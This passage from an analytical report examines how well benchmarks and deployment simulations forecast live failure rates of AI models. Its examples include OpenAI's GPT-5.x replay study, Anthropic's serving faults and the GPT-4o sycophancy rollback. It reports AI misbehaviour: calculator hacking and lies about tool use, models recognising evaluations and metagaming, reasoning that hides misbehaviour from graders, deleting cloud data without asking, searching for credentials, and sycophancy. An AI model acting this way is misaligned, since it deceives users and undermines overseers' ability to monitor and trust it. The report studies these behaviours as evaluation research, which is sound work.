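Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast from their estimates for the paraphrased harmful requests, 7,725 in all. They put 30% of the paraphrases in a test set and treated the other 70% as the deployment. If F(τ) is the share of test paraphrases with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new paraphrases exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

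If 1% of the test paraphrases fail more than a tenth of the time, 100 new paraphrases have a 63% chance of including at least one that fails that often. Angell and colleagues report that such forecasts closely matched results on held-out paraphrases at various levels of τ.

This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set. The deployment was little more than twice the size of the test set, and because the split was random, practically every request had paraphrases in both sets. The result therefore covers new wordings of known requests, and showing whether it extends to new requests would have required holding out entire requests. The formula also forecasts zero risk for any τ above the highest test estimate, because F(τ) is 1 there. Importance sampling supplied the probabilities for both sets, so if it missed some kind of failure in both, the forecast would still agree with the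 deployment estimates.

### When users send different prompts

Let f_test(x) and f_live(x) be the shares of prompt x in the test and in live traffic. Then

benchmark rate = Σ f_test(x) p(x)

live rate = Σ f_live(x) p(x)

Suppose the two sets of prompts agree except for a share δ. Because p(x) lies between 0 and 1, the two rates can differ by at most δ, but δ can be much larger than the benchmark rate. If that rate is 1 in 10,000 and one live prompt in 1,000 is of a different kind, the live rate could be about eleven times the benchmark rate. The worst prompts are even less constrained, since Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of average difference and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their highest scores.

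If the tester knows how the mix differs, reweighting can correct for it. Multiplying and dividing by f_test(x) gives

live rate = Σ f_test(x) × [f_live(x)/f_test(x)] × p(x)

This is importance sampling again, applied to prompts instead of replies. The tester weights each test result by the ratio in brackets and takes the average. If Spanish makes up 1% of the test and 5% of live traffic, each Spanish result gets a weight of five, and every other result gets a weight slightly below one.

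*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which deals with correcting language-model graders, states the two conditions for this kind of reweighting. The same input must have the same chance of each label in both settings, and the test must cover every kind of input that occurs in the target setting. Where the test has no examples, f_test(x) is zero and the ratio has no value. If a share u of live traffic falls in such gaps,

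live rate = (1 − u) × R + u × r

where R is the reweighted rate for the covered traffic and r is the unknown rate for the rest. With R at 1 in 100,000 and u at 1%, the live rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. No choice of weights narrows that range, because the test contains no information about r.

Thin coverage is almost as troublesome. If ten test prompts represent 20% of live traffic, one failure among them adds 2 percentage points to the estimated overall failure rate, and seeing no failures gives little information about rates below 10% in that part of the traffic.

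Testers also can't look up f_live(x) for individual prompts, since most messages are unique, so they have to estimate it, usually for groups such as languages or topics. Weighting by group corrects the balance between groups but not the differences within them. For example, users who ask for help with code may paste in a 2,000-line file, while the coding prompts in the test are short puzzles. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) avoids fixed groups by fitting one statistical model to the prompts of an existing coding benchmark and another to those of a new one. It then uses the ratio of the two models' probabilities as weights to predict a language model's score on the new benchmark. That score is an average, and both sets of prompts are test problems. Estimating a tail rate in live traffic would require accurate ratios for the unusual prompts on which both statistical models have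 the least data.

### How much real prompts vary

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are, to compare English WildChat prompts from different periods, user groups and places. Lower scores mean less overlap. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other. The average score was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, 0.61 between groups of users who differed in when they started or how much they used the service, and 0.05 between regions such as California and Tokyo.

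They then fine-tuned three open models on one set of prompts and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on the kind of prompts used for evaluation. They used GPT-4o to judge the replies.

| Difference between training and evaluation prompts | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 88% | 1% |

The similarity score is a poor predictor of the losses. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more similar than prompts from different periods, yet models mismatched by user group lost about twice as often as models mismatched by period. The design of the comparison over time made it milder, because the better-matched model was also trained on data from the earlier months. A model can also lose a comparison without failing as defined here, because both replies may be acceptable. The measurements do show that even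 prompts collected from real users can be unrepresentative a few months later or in another country.

Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release. They hope past prompts will represent future ones for many risks, but consider this least likely when attackers adapt their prompts to the model they are attacking or when people find new uses for a more capable model.

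### A benchmark that picks the wrong model

Suppose a developer must choose between two models and tests both on hard prompts, because failures on ordinary prompts are too rare to count without a very large sample. Hard prompts make up 0.1% of live traffic. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on hard prompts | 5% | 2% |
| Failures on ordinary prompts | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
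| Benchmark rate (hard prompts only) | 5% | 2% |
| Live rate, 0.1% hard prompts | 6 in 100,000 | 12 in 100,000 |
| Live rate, 1% hard prompts | 51 in 100,000 | 30 in 100,000 |

Model B scores much better than Model A on the benchmark, but its live rate is twice as high. Model A's live rate is 0.001 × 5% plus 0.999 × 0.001%, and most of it comes from hard prompts. Most of Model B's live rate comes from ordinary prompts, which the benchmark left out. Model A is the better choice if hard prompts make up less than about 0.3% of traffic. A developer who doesn't know the share of hard prompts to within a factor of a few can't tell which model to release, however precise the benchmark is.

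Adding some ordinary prompts and reweighting would probably not fix this. With 500 hard and 500 ordinary prompts, there is about a 95% chance that neither model fails on any ordinary prompt. The reweighted failure rates would then be around 5 in 100,000 for A and 2 in 100,000 for B, so B would still wrongly look better, even though the estimate would seem to account for live traffic. With 100,000 ordinary prompts, A would fail about once and B about ten times, which would reveal the difference in most tests.

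If failures on hard prompts are much more severe than the others, the developer may still reasonably prefer B despite its higher live rate.

### What changes besides the users' messages

Even a perfect sample of users' messages would leave other differences between a test and a live product:

- **System instructions.** Operators add their own instructions to every conversation, while a benchmark may use none, or one standard version. The multiple-choice experiment by Jones and colleagues varied only these instructions and still found a wide enough range of failure probabilities to extrapolate from.
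- **Tools.** A chatbot with web search reads pages that no test author wrote. If it can also send messages or change files, a mistake may take effect before anyone reads it.
- **Conversation length.** Users often spread a task over several messages, which lowered scores and made them less predictable in Laban and colleagues' simulations.
- **Serving software.** The live product may use another temperature or truncation setting, choose among several candidates, or filter the output.
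- **The grader.** A test may use a language model with the full answer key, while a live count may depend on user complaints. If the first catches 90% of failures and the second 45%, the measured rate halves with no change in the model.

Reweighting can correct for differences in system instructions, tool output and earlier turns, since these are all part of the prompt, provided the test includes enough examples of each. It can't correct for different serving software, which changes p(x) for an identical prompt, or for a different grader, which changes what counts as a failure. It also can't correct for a model behaving differently because it recognises a test. This is a real possibility, because a classifier in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rated only 14.8% of a set of test prompts as resembling real use.

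Several of these effects can operate at once and offset one another. If system instructions halve the failure rate, longer conversations triple it, and the live grader catches only two-thirds of the failures that the test's grader would, the measured live rate equals the benchmark rate. A comparison with live traffic would then show agreement, but a change in any one of the three effects would make the rates differ.

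## Replaying live conversations before release

A developer whose product is already popular can use conversations that users had with the previous model as realistic prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would fail, then counted its failures after release. Their method, deployment simulation, deletes the old model's last reply from a recorded conversation and has the new model replace it. The prompts need no reweighting as long as users keep sending similar messages.

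The method has five steps:

1. The software samples user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of failure.
4. The researchers fix a grading instruction for each kind of failure. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
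5. After release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. These were the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning (the chain of thought) before replying. All users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and requests through the API, which other companies use to build the models into their software. Both the forecasts and the live counts exclude this traffic, so even a perfect match between them would be no evidence about excluded uses, such as a law firm having the model summarise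 contracts.

Of the 20 categories of failure, 11 are disallowed content, such as hate, sexual content and help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to work in the background. There is no category for incoherent replies. Most ordinary hallucinations are also left out, because false statements count as "fabricated facts" only if the chain of thought indicates that the model knew they were false. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader, and it saw the chain of thought when judging deception.

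### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, along with the tests they would use to judge them. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day, so the results couldn't have influenced the new forecasts. But a developer deciding whether to release the model would have had only the March forecasts. For the older models, the researchers made all their forecasts in hindsight.

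The table gives eight of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Failure | Simulation forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate, GPT-5.2 | Live rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
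| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the live rate, and the worst was 21 times too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5× across all the models in the study, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger.

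### Compared with a benchmark of hard prompts

OpenAI already had a benchmark called Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in live use. For example, GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts but in 0.06% of live replies. The benchmark might still show whether a failure is becoming more or less common.

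The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, which gives 27 changes to predict. The simulation got the direction right in 20 of them and the benchmark in 16. In the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times (92%) and the benchmark seven times (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of this size.

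Three of the benchmark's six errors concern extremism. None of the four models failed on any of its extremism prompts, so the benchmark predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. A benchmark on which every model scores perfectly is a poor guide to live rates, but extremism was so rare in live conversations that two of these three changes involved only a few cases. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and the benchmark seven. That difference comes from two changes in help with violent crime.

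To get rates from the benchmark as well, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

log(live rate) = a × log(benchmark rate) + b

The fits were fragile because they used only three earlier models to estimate two constants, a and b. GPT-5.4 never failed on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and from this the fitted line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0 per 100,000, and the live rate was 11.4.

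The simulation's rates were better in six of the nine categories. The researchers tested the average difference by reversing the sign of each category's difference in every possible combination. Of the 512 combinations, 24 favoured the simulation at least as much as the real data did, so p = 0.047. This figure changed a good deal over the course of the study:

| Version of the analysis | p-value against Challenging Prompts | p-value against GPT-5.2's rates |
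|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, after the simulation changed | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| Final, after correcting errors in both baselines | 0.047 | 0.66 |

Williams and colleagues found the errors in the baselines after seeing the live results. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so there is no sign that they were looking for a favorable result. They still say the final comparison with Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory, even though p is below 0.05.

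### Compared with assuming no change

The last column of that table compares the simulation with the much simpler forecast that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). The median error was roughly 1.5× for both, but the worst error was 21× for the simulation and about 5× for the simpler forecast.

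The average depends heavily on how the test scores each forecast. If the live rate is θ and the forecast is p, the penalty for a rare failure is approximately

θ log(θ/p) − θ + p

For a given multiplicative error, this penalty is proportional to θ, so a twofold error is penalized 100 times as heavily at 300 failures per 100,000 as at 3. Two common failures therefore dominated the result. The simulation did far better on lying about tools and far worse on fabricated facts, and these differences nearly cancelled. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining gap.

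The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. The first comparison favors the simulation, because selecting categories with large changes guarantees that the no-change forecast is off by at least 1.5× in each, and nobody can make that selection before release. Still, the simulation detected several real changes, most clearly the tripling of lies about tools. Developers care more about such changes than about stable categories, so the simulation could be worth running even if it is no more accurate on average.

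### A correlation of 0.91

Across 60 pairs of category and model, the logarithms of the forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean an exact straight line. The live rates for GPT-5.4 range from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000, so anyone who knows that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare can make forecasts that correlate highly with them, without knowing anything about the new model.

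The published rates for GPT-5.4 can be used to check how much of the correlation comes from this. Across the 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts correlate with GPT-5.4's live rates at 0.88, while GPT-5.2's live rates, reused unchanged as forecasts, correlate with them at 0.87. Correlation is also unaffected by any constant bias, so multiplying every forecast by ten would not change it.

### Calculator hacking

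Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their audit, run on a simulation of that model, would have found it before release. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2.

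Chance is an unlikely explanation. In a simulation of 200,000 replies, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would mean about three cases, and the 95% upper limit for three cases is 4.4 per 100,000.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own live conversations. Write A→B for model A answering conversations recorded with model B. The error then splits into two factors:

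forecast/live = (rate for 5.4→5.2)/(rate for 5.4→5.4) × (rate for 5.4→5.4)/(live rate for 5.4)

The first factor measures the effect of users sending different messages, since only the conversations change. The second measures the effect of changing the environment, meaning the software and tools around the model, while the conversations stay the same. The two factors can offset each other.

The test environment was the main cause of the error for calculator hacking and most of the other large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×. Williams and colleagues suspect that the simulation used different software from the live product to generate replies, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging for the method because a developer can repair its own test environment but can't control what users ask.

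Live rates also change while the model stays the same. In the typical category, the rate varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than it did from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also editing the system instructions during those weeks. The forecasts used conversations from the old model's whole deployment, and the researchers now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

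### Simulating the tools

Tool use is harder to reproduce than conversation. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on the state of other systems at that moment. An unreleased model acting on the real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, with the unreleased GPT-5.5 taking over from GPT-5.4. The simulating model could consult four things:

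- the original conversation, including what the tools had returned
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool requests and responses
- read-only access to network services

A judge, also a language model, then saw the real and simulated endings of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it used all four, which is about what guessing would give. When GPT-5.4 was simulated on its own tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to those in real internal use.

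Even if a judge can't spot the difference, the tested model might. The original conversation is also less useful when the new model acts differently from the old one, and new failures may well arise in just those cases.

### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. A second check flagged chains of thought that mentioned being tested for alignment, and a third flagged those that discussed how the model would be graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

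| Measure | Live conversations | Simulation | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Simulated and live conversations contain the same kind of user messages, so their rates should be similar unless the simulated environment was recognizable as a simulation. In ordinary chat, it apparently wasn't. The live conversations judged to be tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

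The standard tests, which included coding and mathematics benchmarks, were often easy to recognise as tests because of signs such as exam-style questions. A more natural benchmark might be harder to recognise. OpenAI notes that many of its own evaluations use real conversations and don't have this problem. Challenging Prompts is one of them, so test recognition probably doesn't explain why it did worse than the simulation.

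In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Metagaming was almost equally common in simulated and real tasks. OpenAI puts more weight on a test in which a judge compared real and simulated endings and picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, but that test measures what the judge noticed, not what Astra did.

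### Using public conversations

Only OpenAI has the live conversations behind these forecasts, so outsiders cannot repeat the study or check it directly. They could instead start from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each regenerate the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts differed from live rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models had the lower live failure rate 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

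External auditors usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5× to 3.1×, but the difference could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat rates and live rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the live rates. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the live one, although the older models in the original conversations did not show this behavior.

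WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Replaying WildChat worked worst for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than in the others. Larger errors in these categories are plausible, but the size of the difference is doubtful. The six make up most of the misalignment categories, so the multiple is hard to reconcile with Sheahan and Carroll's average error of 3.6× for misaligned behaviour.

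Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial test conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality more than serious misalignment. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Without live rates from the other companies, nobody can tell whether either ranking matches what users experience.

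### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that 56 in 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 would violate the harassment policy. The estimate covered the model alone, and OpenAI expected a lower rate in the live product because other safeguards also block bad replies. OpenAI called the method experimental and its biases "sometimes significant".

OpenAI never properly checked its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against live rates. By the time it published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* in July 2026, the simulation had changed so much that OpenAI considered the comparison unfair. It promised to prioritize such checks in future.

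For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had both the new model and GPT-5.5 answer conversations recorded with GPT-5.5, then reported the difference between the two simulations. A bias that affects both models equally cancels out. In the earlier study, this method would have improved the forecast for harassment. The simulated rate fell from 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the live rate rose from 56.0 to 63.4. Reducing GPT-5.2's live rate by the same percentage as the simulated rate gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its live rate than 36.5. But the same adjustment would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, at 81 instead of 92, when the live rate was 110.

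OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. It treated changes as significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories. If 20 categories had not changed, up to about two might still appear significant by chance.

The simulation produced no calculator hacking. The miss for GPT-5.4 makes a forecast of zero for this behaviour somewhat suspect, although the environment had improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error against live rates was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. Some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

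A forecast of use by OpenAI's staff was more accurate. The simulation of internal coding tasks predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take severe misaligned actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. When OpenAI monitored real internal use, it found increases of a similar size.

In the simulation, by contrast, Astra took fewer severe actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, the grader flagged 34 severe actions by Astra (0.063%) and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). If both models were equally prone to such actions, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Astra still had about 57% fewer when the comparison excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness of being evaluated. However, searching for credentials became more common.

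### Failures that a replay can miss

Each simulated conversation ends after one reply from the new model, and the old model wrote all the earlier replies. The new model therefore never continues from its own mistakes, and doing so caused much of the trouble in the simulations by Laban and colleagues. The replay also leaves out any changes in how users write in response to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates, but they don't say how extensive those experiments were.

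The study uses the same grader before and after release, so it tests forecasts of what the grader flags, not of true failures. If a grader wrongly flagged 30 in 100,000 acceptable replies and the true failure rate tripled from 1 to 3 in 100,000, the flag rate would rise only from 31 to 33, and a forecast of 31 would still look accurate. OpenAI has found weaknesses of this kind in grading for fabricated facts. The GPT-5.6 card describes its grader as less precise in that category, and the GPT-5.5 card says that removing personal details from conversations may cause false flags.

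Graders that rely on the chain of thought may also miss more failures in newer models. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning. If the grader caught 90% of Sol's severe actions but only 45% of Astra's (invented figures), the true counts would be about 81 and 76 instead of 73 and 34. OpenAI's tests suggest that a grader can recognise many highly destructive actions without the reasoning, so detection of those probably falls less than in this example.

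Old conversations can't show what people will do with abilities that the old model lacked. The releases in the study were fairly small steps within one series of models, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Rare failures are the hardest to reach. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

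New kinds of failure must be even more common before an audit is likely to notice them. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate above about 1 in 35,000, and an audit of some 700,000 live conversations found none. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion depends on their assumption that the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times. So far the audit has detected only calculator hacking, which was fairly common, and it did so in hindsight. Even if the assumption is right, a product with 3 billion replies a day could produce a new kind of failure about 86,000 times a day without exceeding the 1 in 35,000 rate.

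Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as in stratified sampling. This would help with rare failures that old conversations can trigger, but not with failures that depend on something users couldn't do when those conversations took place.

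## Observations of released systems and trials with users

After release, developers can look for failures in live traffic and user reports, and outsiders can test the product or watch people use it. Such observations have revealed failures that pre-release tests missed. Few of them give a live failure rate, because calculating one requires counting the other outputs as well as the failures.

### A serving fault that no benchmark caught

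Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three faults in the company's serving software made some replies from its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025.

From 5 August, the software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially about 0.8%, to servers configured for much longer prompts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. For requests made through Amazon's cloud service, the share peaked at 0.18%.

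About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests affected could be much lower, because active users send many. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 44 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error. The errors were not independent, however, because the routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore got a run of worse replies while others noticed nothing, and asking again often didn't help.

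These percentages are the shares of requests that reached the wrong server. They aren't tail rates, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the resulting replies fell below any quality threshold. It gives no percentage of requests for the other two faults.

Both of those faults affected how the software chose tokens. A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so an English reply might contain Thai characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The other fault was in truncation. Anthropic uses top-p sampling, usually at 0.99 or 0.999, which requires the software to compare token probabilities held on many chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token from the allowed set.

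Engineers had added a workaround for this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. That bug made a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together.

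In the earlier example of Australia's capital, dropping "Canberra" and rescaling the rest would raise the probability of "Sydney" from 1.5% to 75%. The model's own probabilities would be unaffected, so testing the model on other hardware would show no problem.

Claude users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations users hadn't reported. The token-selection bug was hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

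An average score would hardly have changed. If the wrong server lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and 0.8% of requests were affected, the average would fall by roughly 0.16 points, while a 1,000-question benchmark with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. In the worst hour the average would have fallen by roughly 3.2 points, but measuring that drop would have required running the benchmark on the live servers during that hour. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

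Complaints revealed the faults, but they can't be used to measure how often the faults occur, because users don't report errors they don't notice. The undercount is largest for plausible errors. A user will notice Thai characters in an English reply, for example, but may believe a claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

### A failure that users liked

Users may approve of a failure. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT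 had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

The update had passed its offline tests and done well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of users on the old model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive signals from users.

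A larger test of the same kind would not have helped, because the offline tests weren't designed to detect sycophancy and sycophancy could improve the A/B test's results. The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings influenced both the training and the decision to release. This is similar to the earlier case, where a developer uses the reward model as the grader and passes every failure that the reward overrates.

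OpenAI found that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This can raise the live rate of harmful agreement even if the model doesn't change.

In its explanation, OpenAI didn't say what share of replies was sycophantic, so the incident can't be compared with a benchmark rate. It shows that a failure can pass offline tests, expert review and a trial with real users, yet become obvious within days of release. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests and promising to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good.

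### Live changes beside test results

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported both test results and estimated changes in live traffic for a single update, which reached users on 3 October 2025 (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). The report covers three kinds of conversation in which a bad reply could do serious harm. OpenAI counted a reply as a failure if it didn't fully comply with the company's written description of the desired behaviour.

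| Kind of conversation | Failures on the test, old and new GPT-5 | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in live traffic | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% and 8% | 89% | 65% | 0.01% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% and 9% | 61% | 65% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% and 3% | 94% | 80% | 0.03% |

Each test had more than 1,000 conversations, which OpenAI selected because they were likely to provoke bad replies. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent production traffic. They might still predict the proportional change in production error rates, and readers can use the table to check this.

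The test correctly predicted that failures would fall in all three kinds of conversation. For suicide and self-harm, it also came close on the size of the drop: failures fell to 39% of their old rate on the test and about 35% in live use. That match may be partly luck, because the live figure also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced over the same period. The test implied that failures would fall to 11% of their old rate for mental-health emergencies and 6% for emotional reliance, but in live use they fell to 35% and 20%, more than three times the predicted levels. The update may have helped more on the hard cases chosen for the test than on the cases users typically bring.

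OpenAI published the percentage changes in its live failure rates but not the rates themselves. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. At 3 billion messages a day, the 0.05% that show signs of suicidal thinking amount to 1.5 million. If 3.5% of the replies to those messages failed, there would be about 52,000 failures a day, compared with about 5,000 at 0.35%.

The live estimates also depend on software that finds the relevant conversations. Because such conversations are so rare, many of those it flags may be false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. The estimates also leave out any it misses. If the software tends to miss messages that express distress indirectly, and the model handles those messages worst, monitoring will make the model look safer than it is.

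People don't fully agree on what counts as a good reply. Mental-health clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, but pairs of clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time. With this much disagreement, a measured failure rate of 3% or 8% depends heavily on whose judgement the grader copies.

OpenAI expects its definitions and tools to change, so future measurements may not be comparable with these. The study of deployment simulation later found that replies encouraging emotional reliance became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But it measured them as a share of all replies and used different grading instructions, so its results can't show whether the 80% fall of October 2025 lasted.

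### Multiplying a benchmark rate by traffic

Outsiders cannot monitor live traffic, so they sometimes multiply a benchmark rate by the number of requests. In April 2026, this method produced widely repeated figures about AI Overviews, the machine-written answers at the top of some Google search results.

At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI startup Oumi typed questions from SimpleQA, a factual benchmark built by OpenAI, into Google and checked the AI overviews. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated copy of the *Times* article, reports that across 4,326 searches the answers were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between the two tests. The article concludes that Google, which handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, provides tens of millions of wrong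 answers every hour.

Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, estimates more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, which is 10% of all searches. That would be right only if every search showed an AI Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, uses the same study to estimate up to 225 billion a year. This is about 26 million an hour, or 9% of half of all searches.

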